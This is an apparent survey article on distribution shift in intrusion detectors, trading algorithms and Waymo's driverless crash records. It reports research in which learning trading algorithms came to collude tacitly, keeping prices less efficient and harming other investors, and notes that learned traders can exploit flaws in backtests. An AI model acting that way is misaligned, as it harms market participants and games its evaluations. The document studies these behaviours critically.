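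In both cases the adjustment brought the model's stated confidence much closer to its real accuracy, so an operator who monitored only that gap would have thought the detector had recovered on both days. Even after the successful repair, the detector flagged 18% of harmless flows, far too many for a network where attacks are rare.

The same institute produced both datasets with the same feature-extraction software, so a detector could do worse on an unrelated network. But one dataset covers mixed attacks on an office-style network and the other covers only floods, so the test can't separate the effect of a new network from the effect of a narrower set of attacks.

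### The retraining loop

The usual remedy for drift is to monitor the traffic, raise an alarm when it changes, label some recent flows, train a new model on them, and replace the old model if the new one is better.

Most monitors compare recent traffic with a reference sample. Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, give each feature $i$ a drift score $s_i$ from a statistical test and weight it by $w_i$, the feature's importance to the model:

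$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i.$$

An alarm is raised when $S$ passes a threshold, and a large change in a feature that the model ignores has little effect on $S$. The experiment used a year of encrypted traffic from a Czech network's backbone, and the classes were more than a hundred types of traffic rather than attacks. One copy of the classifier was never retrained. The other was retrained after each alarm, with the newest flows replacing the oldest in its training data, and was much more accurate over the year. This is good evidence that retraining can keep up with ordinary drift when correct labels are available, but weaker evidence for attacks, where labels are harder to get.

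An alarm also doesn't show that a new model would do better. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* logged 250 alarms and found almost no correlation (between −0.01 and 0.05) between the strength of the alarm and the benefit of replacing the model. The old model's recent loss of accuracy correlated much more strongly with the benefit (about 0.7 in magnitude), partly because a model that has got worse has more room for improvement. Measuring that loss requires labels.

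Monitors that track errors can also miss the change. ADWIN, a standard method that tracks the model's error rate, used 800 labels per run in the same study and rarely raised an alarm at its default settings. In a test with port scans (probes for open services), updates triggered by ADWIN raised balanced accuracy by 0.7 points, while those triggered by a monitor that compared inputs raised it by 9.4 points. Tuning ADWIN might have helped, but the researchers didn't try it.

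Finding attacks to label takes a lot of work because they are rare. If a fraction $\pi$ of flows are attacks, an analyst who picks flows at random has to inspect about $1/\pi$ flows to find each attack. In the earlier example of a network with 100 malicious flows a day, collecting 2,000 attack examples would take 20 days even if analysts found every one. In the study's simulation, starting with flows that the current detector had flagged cut the work by a factor of five to eight. But attacks that the detector misses would then seldom become training examples.

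*Navigating the Latent Manifold* presented DriftXpert in September 2026, a system that selects only the flows that look new for analysts to label. It converts flows into a neural network's internal representation, groups the old ones into clusters and marks a new flow as an outlier if it lies unusually far from the centre of its cluster. In one company's traffic, DriftXpert's builders counted 1,357 drifted flows among 42,875 from the second month, about 3%, so labelling only those would save a lot of work.

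It is less clear how well DriftXpert picks out drifted flows. In a test where only a small part of the traffic had drifted, its precision, averaged over drifted and unchanged flows, was 50.07%. Because drifted flows were rare, nearly all the flows it labeled unchanged were bound to be unchanged, so its precision for that class must have been close to 100%. Its precision for drifted flows must therefore have been close to zero, and analysts checking the flows it flagged would have spent nearly all their time on ones that hadn't drifted.

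### Updates that make the detector worse

*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, also from September 2026, focuses on the last two steps of the loop, comparison and replacement. The researchers built streams of real flows from the three public datasets, gradually replacing old traffic with new. The old model had trained on 2,000 harmless flows and 2,000 attacks. Each new model trained on 512 of each and had to reuse the old model's preprocessing, which rescales the features and reduces them to eight numbers.

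Under these conditions, accepting every replacement the loop proposed could do more harm than good. When there was no drift and replacements were proposed at random, replacing the model cut balanced accuracy on all three datasets, by 0.75 to 4.75 points. Under real change in ToN-IoT, replacement cut it by an average of 4.95 points in one set of 30 runs. The typical run lost 2.4 points, but seven lost more than ten.

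The researchers traced the average harm to the two handicaps. When each new model fitted its own preprocessing, the loss of 4.95 points on ToN-IoT became a gain of 1.03 on the same streams. Without drift, some harm remained until the new models also had 2,000 examples per class:

| Change in balanced accuracy after replacement, no drift | 512 examples per class | 2,000 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
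| CICIDS2017 (port scans) | −1.70 | +0.19 |
| UNSW-NB15 (reconnaissance) | −0.65 | −0.02 |
| ToN-IoT (scanning) | −0.24 | −0.01 |

A fair comparison therefore requires that each model fit its own preprocessing, have a similar amount of training data, and be tested on the same stream. Identical flows must also stay on the same side of the split. When they did, the larger training set still improved results under drift by 0.38 to 1.67 points, mostly by reducing false alarms. Training sets with the same number of flows can differ in how much information they contain, because 2,000 flows from one afternoon usually vary less than 2,000 from a month.

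These conditions suit a researcher who wants to rank methods. An operator often can't meet them, because recent labelled attacks are scarce and the loop will tend to produce new models trained on too little data. One safeguard is to test both models on 32 freshly labelled flows and keep the old one unless the new one does better. Without drift, this check recovered nearly all the loss caused by the smaller training set. When both models had equal data, it had no benefit on average.

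The check relies on a sample with equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows. The study found that the protection disappeared when 1% of traffic was hostile. At that rate, 32 flows picked at random contain no attack about 72% of the time.

Caution about replacing a model also limits recovery when the old model has already failed. In the replay from Wednesday to Friday, replacing the model every time a new one was proposed raised balanced accuracy by 35.3 points. The 32-flow check reduced the gain to 28.8 points, and the strictest statistical rule, which almost never approved a new model, reduced it to 0.9.

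None of the study's 13 replays of traffic in its original order showed net harm from always replacing the model. But ToN-IoT, the dataset with the largest losses, has no timestamps, so the researchers couldn't replay it this way. Their main classifier was also more fragile than others they tried, and it wrongly flagged 27% to 31% of harmless flows in two of the datasets under drift. The study therefore shows how an update can do harm, but how often this happens on a live network, and how much harm it does, remain unknown. The researchers advise operators to monitor each new model after installing it and to make sure they can restore the old one, which also helps when an update is faulty.

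### What retraining forgets

*Navigating the Latent Manifold* reports almost total catastrophic forgetting in a test on CICIDS2018. After five passes of ordinary training on new data, a detector caught 99.9% of the new attacks and 0.01% of the old ones. DriftXpert caught almost all the new attacks and 85% of the old ones.

DriftXpert updates a detector without storing old traffic. It freezes the network's first layer, trains the rest to represent new flows much as the old model would, and averages the old and new weights. Its results on public datasets don't show how quickly a detector forgets in practice, because those datasets were divided by how different the flows were, not by time.

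Their test on a large company's traffic comes closer. It used several months of traffic from early 2026, with earlier months as the old data and later ones as the new. The company's existing security system supplied the labels and experts checked them, though an attack that both missed would count as harmless. The percentages below follow from the recall figures in the paper:

| Detector | Old attacks caught | Old harmless flows flagged | New attacks caught | New harmless flows flagged |
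|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old traffic only | 95.0% | 3.3% | 89.1% | 1.6% |
| Trained on new traffic only | 83.9% | 29.1% | 96.4% | 0.8% |
| DriftXpert | 96.1% | 19.9% | 98.1% | 0.8% |
| A-NIDS | 94.4% | 32.6% | 96.9% | 1.1% |
| SSF | 69.7% | 7.0% | 61.3% | 1.6% |
| OWAD | 10.6% | 9.5% | 5.6% | 6.9% |

DriftXpert had the best results on new traffic and still recognised old attacks. It partly forgot old harmless traffic, where its false-positive rate rose from 3.3% to 19.9%, so its F1 score for attacks was only 75% on old traffic, compared with 97% on new. These figures imply that about a quarter of the old test flows were attacks. On a network where attacks are much rarer, the same false-positive rate would mean that hardly any alarms were correct. How much this forgetting matters depends on whether the old traffic returns, as it would with a job that runs only at the end of the year.

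The detector that never updated still caught 89% of the new attacks, so several months of change had reduced its performance only moderately. SSF and OWAD, two published methods for updating detectors, did much worse. These comparisons come from the DriftXpert paper itself, and another team might have set up the rival methods better. Still, like the model-promotion study, they suggest that updating a detector can be worse than leaving it alone.

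Forgetting an old rule is sometimes useful. *IDSForge* updates its rules when analysts find too many false alarms, and it generates artificial examples from the existing rules so that it keeps accepting the traffic it accepted before. *IDSForge* proves that an update doesn't lose old rules. But in the earlier example of the retired remote-administration tool, the old rule is the problem. Because it causes no false alarms that would prompt an update, someone would have to remove it by hand.

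### When an attacker chooses the shift

In nearly all these experiments, the attackers don't respond to the detector. Whoever staged or launched the recorded attacks didn't know which detector would later be tested on them. A real attacker can look for the kind of change that a particular detector handles worst. Average performance over past shifts therefore probably overstates how well a detector will work in deployment, even when researchers split the data by time and keep the networks separate.

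Retraining gives the attacker a second opportunity, because the detector learns partly from the attacker's own traffic. Someone who can influence the training examples, the alarms or the flows used to compare models may be able to influence which model the operator installs. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* assumes that nobody has tampered with any of the three. In an early test, its comparison step still prevented harm after the researchers flipped up to 40% of the labels at random, but an attacker wouldn't choose the errors at random. DriftXpert's threat model also leaves out drift that an adversary creates on purpose.

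Automatic labels make this risk worse. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* cites work by Kan and colleagues in which a malware detector gradually got worse as it retrained on its own unverified labels, because its mistakes became training data. Having analysts verify the labels keeps those mistakes out of the training data, and comparing models on flows not used in training makes a bad update easier to catch. Both steps take time, and the old model keeps missing the attack that prompted the update until the new one is in place.

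## Experiments on trading algorithms

Replaying recorded data is a fair way to test an intrusion detector that only raises alarms, but it is less fair for a trading algorithm, whose orders would have changed the recorded prices. Researchers can replay a crash for any number of algorithms, but they already know how it ended, and if an algorithm contains a language model, the model's training data may include the outcome.

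### From backtest to live account

Trading firms can try out an algorithm in several ways before trusting it with much money:

| Trial | How it works | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | The algorithm trades on past prices | The effect of its own orders, and any conditions missing from the data |
| Walk-forward test | Builders fit it to one stretch of history, test it on the next, then move both forward | The same, and the builders still know the whole history |
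| Simulated market | Programs play the other traders and respond to its orders | Anything real traders do that the programs don't |
| Paper trading | It receives live prices and places imaginary orders | The effect of its orders, and whether anyone would have accepted them |
| Small live account | It trades real money in small amounts | The effect of full-sized orders, and any crisis that doesn't happen during the trial |

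A common rule of thumb puts the price impact of an order, as a fraction of the price, at

$$\text{impact} \approx \sigma\sqrt{q},$$

where $\sigma$ is the stock's daily volatility and $q$ is the order's share of the day's trading volume. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, charges simulated traders this amount on top of other costs. Suppose a stock has a daily volatility of 2% and an algorithm gains 0.1% per trade before impact. An order for 0.01% of the day's volume costs 0.02%, so the trade makes money. At 0.25% of the volume, the impact uses up the whole gain, and at 1% the algorithm loses money on every trade. A small live account would show only the profit. If volatility triples in a crisis, so does the cost of each order.

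Historical data don't show how a trader's own orders would have moved prices (market impact), but a simulated market can. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) therefore built one with changing conditions. Its learned trader earned about 1.3% a year in the simulation, compared with 0.8% for a standard formula, but this result depends on how closely the simulator resembles a real market.

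The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that learned traders can also exploit flaws in a backtest or its cost model. A milder version of this problem is learning from noise. Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026) describes a program that had to buy or sell a set amount during the day and choose when to trade. When it was trained with soft actor-critic, tiny changes in the situation led to very different orders. The firm found no sensible reason for these jumps and thought the policy had probably fitted noise. Starting each practice day from a random position didn't fix it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learned only from fresh data, gave smoother behaviour and higher profits. Yet even the erratic policy made more money than a hand-written rule in the final comparison, so profit alone wouldn't have revealed the fault.

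### How well backtests predict later results

Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote and tested trading algorithms. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 of them. It compared each algorithm's backtest with its simulated results on at least six months of later prices, which the algorithm's author couldn't have used for tuning.

The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance ($R^2 < 0.025$). Volatility, maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak), and whether the algorithm hedged its positions were better predictors. A machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtest reached an $R^2$ of 0.17 on algorithms it hadn't seen. The gap between backtest and later results was larger for developers who had run more backtests, as theory predicts when algorithms are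 selected from many backtests.

Some of this poor prediction is unavoidable, because six months of returns are mostly luck. Suppose the algorithms' true annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.7. Luck over six months adds a standard deviation of about 1.4, so even the true ratios would predict the results with an $R^2$ of only about 0.20. An untuned five-year backtest would reach about 0.14. On these assumptions, the combined model came close to the maximum, while the backtested Sharpe ratio lacked most of the predictive power an untuned backtest would have had. Tuning could explain that loss, but so could a change in market conditions.

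### Meeting an unfamiliar market

Yang (2026), in *When Valid Signals Fail*, tested how learned traders cope with such a change. The traders learned by reinforcement on 2023 and 2024 data for 21 heavily traded American stocks. Yang then ran them on the first half of 2025, when tariffs shook the markets, and on the calmer second half. One version received only prices and indicators computed from them. Others also received a language model's scores for the daily news, economic indicators such as bond yields and expected volatility, or both. These are averages over five training runs with different random seeds:

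| Inputs | Return, tariff shock | Maximum drawdown, tariff shock | Sharpe ratio, tariff shock | Sharpe ratio, calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | −5.0% | 34.9% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Prices and news scores | −16.4% | 42.1% | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| Prices and economic indicators | −6.2% | 34.8% | −0.01 | 1.10 |
| All three | −13.9% | 38.7% | −0.27 | 1.04 |

All four versions lost money in the shock. They made money in the calm period, but holding a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index had a Sharpe ratio of 1.76. In the shock, the returns of the price-only version had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between seeds, and no other version's returns differed from them by a statistically significant amount. Economic indicators reduced that standard deviation to about 10 points without raising the average return. Trading costs between zero and 0.5% didn't change the ranking of the price-only and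 combined versions in the one seed that Yang checked.

Yang concludes that the news scores contained real information that the trader couldn't use once the regime changed. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the scores were nearly worthless from the start. A trader that learned to rely on noise could lose money without any change of regime. The scores' average rank correlation with the next five days' returns was at most 0.04 in the training period. Yang also chose the language model's instructions based on their results in January 2025, and their predictive score was slightly negative in February.

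### Detecting a new regime or preparing for the worst

A trader can try to recognise a new regime and change its behaviour. Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, trained a program on 2010–2017 to divide money between an S&P 500 fund and cash, or to bet against the fund. They tuned it on 2018–2019 and tested it on 2020–2022, which includes the COVID crash and the 2022 bear market. A hand-written rule identifies the regime from the recent price trend and from the VIX, an index of the volatility that investors expect. Each regime has a target position $w^*$, from 100% in a calm rising market to −80% in a crisis, where a negative number is a bet on falling prices. The program's position mixes this target with the learned network's choice $a$:

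$$w = 0.4\,a + 0.6\,w^*.$$

If the network always chose to stay fully invested, a switch from calm to crisis would take the position from 100% to −8%.

The program returned 27.6% over the three test years, with a cost of 0.1% on each trade. Its maximum drawdown was 18.5%, compared with 34.1% for holding the fund. A learned trader that was penalised for drawdowns had a smaller drawdown of 9.5%, but it returned 5.9%. Duong and Huynh attribute the gains to the rule and the network together. They designed the rule when the events of 2020 were already well known. Over five seeds, a trader with no regime rule had a better average Sharpe ratio and a smaller average drawdown, though a lower return, so detecting the regime wasn't necessary to limit the losses.

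*Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) notes that a detector that reacts slowly leaves the wrong policy in use after the market has changed, while one that reacts quickly causes needless switching. The change also has to appear in the detector's inputs. *FineFT* (2025) describes a sudden shift in Bitcoin trading indicators in autumn 2022 and attributes it to US inflation figures. Its trader received only market data, so it could not detect the cause.

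Worst-case training does not require a system to recognise a regime. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, applied it to a market maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it. The market maker earns the difference when both orders go through, but it can lose much more if the price moves while it holds shares. The researchers trained one version against the worst price and order movements within a set distance of those their model predicted, and another with ordinary reinforcement learning.

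Both versions of the trading algorithm learned in a stable simulated market and then faced several kinds of stress. When sellers flooded in, the robust version ended the day with an average of 53 shares, compared with 125 for the non-robust version. Its Sharpe ratio was 23.4 rather than 12.9, and its profit was only 0.5% lower. When orders were less likely to find a counterparty, the robust version earned 10% less than the non-robust one.

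Chen and colleagues also tested the method on real market data. The table shows average profits in 2020, for robust versions that they selected by either profit or Sharpe ratio on separate validation data:

| Stock | Ordinary training | Robust, selected by profit | Robust, selected by Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (heavily traded) | 419 | 468 | 207 |
| Tesla (heavily traded) | 1,394 | 1,547 | 1,067 |
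| McCormick (thinly traded) | −669 | −610 | −721 |
| Twilio (thinly traded) | −74 | 92 | −152 |

Robust training raised the Sharpe ratio for both heavily traded stocks, but the market maker still lost money in McCormick, where the ordinary version's loss was about seven times its 2019 loss. In Twilio, whether the robust version made or lost money depended on the selection rule. Chen and colleagues say that robustness becomes more valuable under stress, but their figures are mixed. For Tesla, for example, the best robust version tripled the Sharpe ratio in 2019 and multiplied it by 2.5 in 2020.

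Even when the prices were real, the model filled the market maker's orders using a formula based only on their distance from the current price. In a real crash, other traders are most eager to sell to a market maker just before the price falls further. The model omits this effect, so the results probably understate the losses.

Neither experiment compares regime detection with worst-case training on the same task. Detection lets a trader take full risk in calm periods, but it doesn't help if the warning signs come late. Worst-case training needs no warning, but it keeps the trader cautious every day, which reduces profit. In the Apple stock test, the worst-case-trained version with the best Sharpe ratio made half the profit of the ordinary trader.

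### How language models leak the future

The training data of a language model finished in 2026 includes text about the markets of 2022, so a backtest on 2022 may partly test the model's memory. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

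Researchers often instruct the model in a backtest to ignore what it knows about later events, as in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), but the instruction doesn't remove the knowledge. They can hide names and dates, which makes a period harder to recognise, or train a model only on text from before the test date. They can also restrict the test to recent months, but this shortens the sample, and *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that short test windows make language-model strategies look better than they are.

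News data can leak future information into a backtest even if the model has memorized nothing. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 16:05 is paired with the closing price from 16:00. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data that bought a stock after good company news and bet against it after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when it had to wait until the next morning's opening price to act on evening news.

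Wang's test for leaks of future data replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen moment with random ones, then checks whether any of the model's inputs from before that moment change. The test caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, as long as the chosen moment fell on a day when the model made a decision. If it fell on another day, the test could miss leaks that lasted a single evening.

### Contests among language-model traders

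Live contests such as LiveTradeBench, AI-Trader and Agent Market Arena avoid these leaks, because nobody knows tomorrow's prices. But nobody can repeat a live contest or enter a newer model for the same days.

LiveTradeBench's test lasted 50 trading days, a period over which luck moves a measured annual Sharpe ratio by about 2.2 in either direction. It would take about eight years to tell apart two traders whose true ratios differ by 1 if their returns were uncorrelated. If their returns had a correlation of 0.8, because both mostly held the same market, it would still take more than a year and a half.

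The models themselves add more randomness. Wang ran six small and mid-sized models from four companies through three market periods, making one decision a week. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A live contest could run nine copies of each model side by side, which would cut this error in the difference between two models to about 2 points but wouldn't reduce the effect of market luck.

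A ranking from one regime also tends to reward whoever took the right amount of risk for it. These are Wang's average returns with names and dates hidden:

| | 2026 (rising) | 2022 (falling) | 2020 (crash and rebound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
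| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 came fifth in 2026 and first in 2022, when it took almost no market risk. Each Claude figure comes from a single run. The 2020 returns are also inflated, because the traders chose from companies that are large today, and so had done well since 2020.

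In the 2026 column, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B traded only on dates after their training data ended, and all three trailed the index fund. Across 91 runs, Wang found no statistically significant return beyond what the models' exposure to the market and to broad investment styles would have earned. A single run is a weak test, because its extra return would have to exceed about 14% a year to be significant. But the average extra return over all runs was −2.3% a year, and the models' trades did about as well as random choices from the same industry sector on the same days. Larger models might do better.

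The crash replay is the most direct evidence on rare events. When the market peaked on 19 February 2020, the models had an average of 69% of their money in stocks. By the time it bottomed out on 23 March, they had cut that share to 14%. Most of the rebound was over by the end of June, but they had raised the share to only 42%. Every model's training data ran past 2022, so they may have read about that rebound, but they still sold near the bottom. However, they followed risk limits well. A prompt rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets cut GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and its maximum drawdown by 9.4 percentage points.

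### Markets made of learning traders

When several traders learn in the same market, each must adapt to the others. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a frozen market maker earned the most against a mix of opponents, but one that kept learning had steadier earnings. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) found that a market maker trained alongside a robust rival coped to some degree with hostile market conditions that were absent from its training.

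Trading algorithms that learn can also adopt behaviour that harms everyone else. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated algorithms that traded on private information about an asset's value. The algorithms learned to keep their profits above the competitive level without communicating or being programmed to collude.

Two traders can both make more money if they both buy less. Suppose they know that a share is worth \$12 more than its price, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price they both pay by \$1. If each buys 400 shares, the price rises by \$8 and each makes \$1,600. If each buys 300, the price rises by \$6 and each makes \$1,800. But a trader who buys 400 while the other buys 300 makes \$2,000 and leaves the other with \$1,500, so each is tempted to buy more.

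Dou and colleagues found that a price trigger can curb this temptation. If the price rises by \$7 instead of \$6, the other trader buys aggressively for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable. This works only if other people's trades don't move the price enough to hide the cheating. An earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), also describes collusion through biased learning. A trader may try a large order, lose money by bad luck and rarely try it again, so it never learns that large orders are profitable on average. Either way, the price moves less toward the share's true value, and other investors learn less from it.

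The simulation relies on strong assumptions. Hao Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, says that the trading game repeats endlessly, the traders use a simple method called Q-learning, and the researchers judge behaviour only after learning has settled. Real traders seldom have that long before the market regime changes or a new competitor arrives. The experiment shows that collusion can emerge without intent in a simulation, but not that it does in real markets.

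Automated selling can lower prices and so trigger more selling, as it did in the 2010 flash crash, but none of these simulations tests whether many learning traders would all sell in a falling market. Wang's replay gives some reason for concern. During the 2020 crash, the models' share in stocks fell from 69% to 14%. Falling prices alone would have cut it only to about 60%, so most of the drop came from selling. The replay used recorded prices, so these sales couldn't affect them. If such models managed a large part of the market, their sales would push prices down further, and those lower prices would appear in the next prompt. Traders that share one regime rule, such as Duong and Huynh's, could have the same problem, because a jump in the VIX would make them all sell on the same day.

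## Crash records of driverless fleets

A fleet's crash record reflects how the whole system performs on real roads, with the perception errors and unexpected situations that most experiments leave out. But the operator decides where and when its cars drive, so a low crash rate can come from good driving, easy conditions or both. Researchers try to separate the two by comparing the fleet with people who drive in similar conditions.

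### Making the rates comparable

Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes of automated cars on US public roads to the regulator, NHTSA. Crash figures for human drivers come mostly from police reports, which omit many minor crashes. Waymo explains on its safety page how it accounts for the differences.

The company takes data on human drivers' crashes and mileage from state records for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, because crashes are more common in dense districts.

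NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo corrects for this by dividing the human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%. Without the correction, its latest reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no correction for crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to Waymo.

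Researchers also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and total human mileage includes both drivers' miles. US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the lower figure would make the fleet look almost 1.8 times as bad as it is.

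Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. This avoids disputes about blame and matches the figures for human drivers, which also include drivers who did nothing wrong. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either.

### Results by crash type

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Waymo employees wrote the paper, though it passed peer review. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious crashes than human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and the rate of airbag crashes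 was 91% lower.

By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. The table compares the injury crashes listed on Waymo's safety page with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts and allow for chance but not for errors in the figures for human drivers.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
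|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | −94% to −98% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | −36% to −58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | −84% to −97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | −90% to −100% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% | −69% to −91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | −74% to −94% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% | −37% to −73% |
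| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% | −63% to −92% |
| All types | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

There were also 82% fewer crashes that deployed an airbag in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can do less to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind, although braking abruptly may make this more likely.

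### Checks by outsiders

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is the most useful independent check. The researchers used Waymo's published mileage but handled unreported crashes differently. They read the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. Of 736 crashes across all companies, they kept 159, including doubtful cases, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

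Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles also rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, but the interval for that estimate just includes no difference. Waymo's estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly above the human rate, but with only three cases, the data can't show whether Waymo was better or worse.

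The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there, but Teoh and colleagues found 1.27, or about 1.87 after correcting for unreported crashes. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same correction closes almost all of the gap between the two sources. The remaining gap in San Francisco is probably mostly due to geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the entire urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where it drives most. Waymo's approach better matches where its cars go, but its 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on the weighting. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 64% lower than a human rate of 1.87.

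Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study had nobody inside, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person who can get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint on driverless crashes of several companies, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes fell by about as much as its injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

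Insurance claims show similar results, though Waymo took part in that research too. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

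### Deaths

Waymo's safety page combines deaths with serious injuries. The company says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes alone.

In the IIHS data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets in Waymo's first four urban areas, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, roughly 6 human-driven vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. The national death rate for 2025 would give about 3 deaths, but it includes freeways and rural roads and counts people rather than vehicles.

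Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-or-fatal crashes than expected, a 94.8% reduction, which implies that about 58 were expected and 3 occurred. At most three crashes in the comparison were therefore fatal, unless there were others for which Waymo couldn't obtain a police report. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports through 2024, so any fatal crashes came later.

| Fatal crashes among the three | Waymo's fatal-crash rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
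|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 62% |
| 1 | 0.4% to 93% |
| 2 | 4% to 121% |
| 3 | 10% to 147% |

Two or three fatal crashes would be consistent with a fatal crash rate higher than human drivers', and even zero would be consistent with a rate more than half as high as theirs.

The expected number is uncertain. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. A person who drove only on slow streets would probably have fewer than 6. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo had three such crashes where 58 were expected, a reduction of between 85% and 99%, although a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate.

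### New cities, freeways and weather

The most informative miles about distribution shift are those driven in places or conditions new to the system. Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's crash rate to be 3% above the human rate in Austin, based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. The interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, which is too wide to show whether the move had made the cars safer or more dangerous.

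Waymo now has longer records in two of its newer cities. Its injury-crash rate is 84% below the human benchmark in Austin, after 21.1 million miles, and 87% below it in Atlanta, after 8.6 million. This is good evidence that its performance carried over to both. All 271.3 million miles in the comparison come from five cities, and none come from cities where Waymo has only recently started.

The comparison also excludes freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate estimate. The surface-street rate is a poor substitute because vehicles on freeways travel faster, merge more and have fewer safe places to stop.

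None of the five cities gets much snow, so neither the human nor the Waymo figures cover it. The data include crashes in rain, but calculating a crash rate for rain would require mileage by weather. In the IIHS study, 2 of the 64 Waymo crashes (3%) happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of human crashes. If Waymo drives less in the rain than people do, the lower share is not evidence of better wet-weather driving.

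Waymo had 41% of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, but these shares alone would mislead by making Waymo look worse at night. Waymo says the share of driving done overnight is about four times as high for its fleet as for an average person, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Human crash rates are also higher late at night, and Waymo's benchmark can't adjust for this because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

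Operators can also keep difficult conditions out of their crash records by not driving in them, as Waymo did after the flooding recall. People still drive in those conditions, and their crashes count towards the human rate.

### Pooling over time

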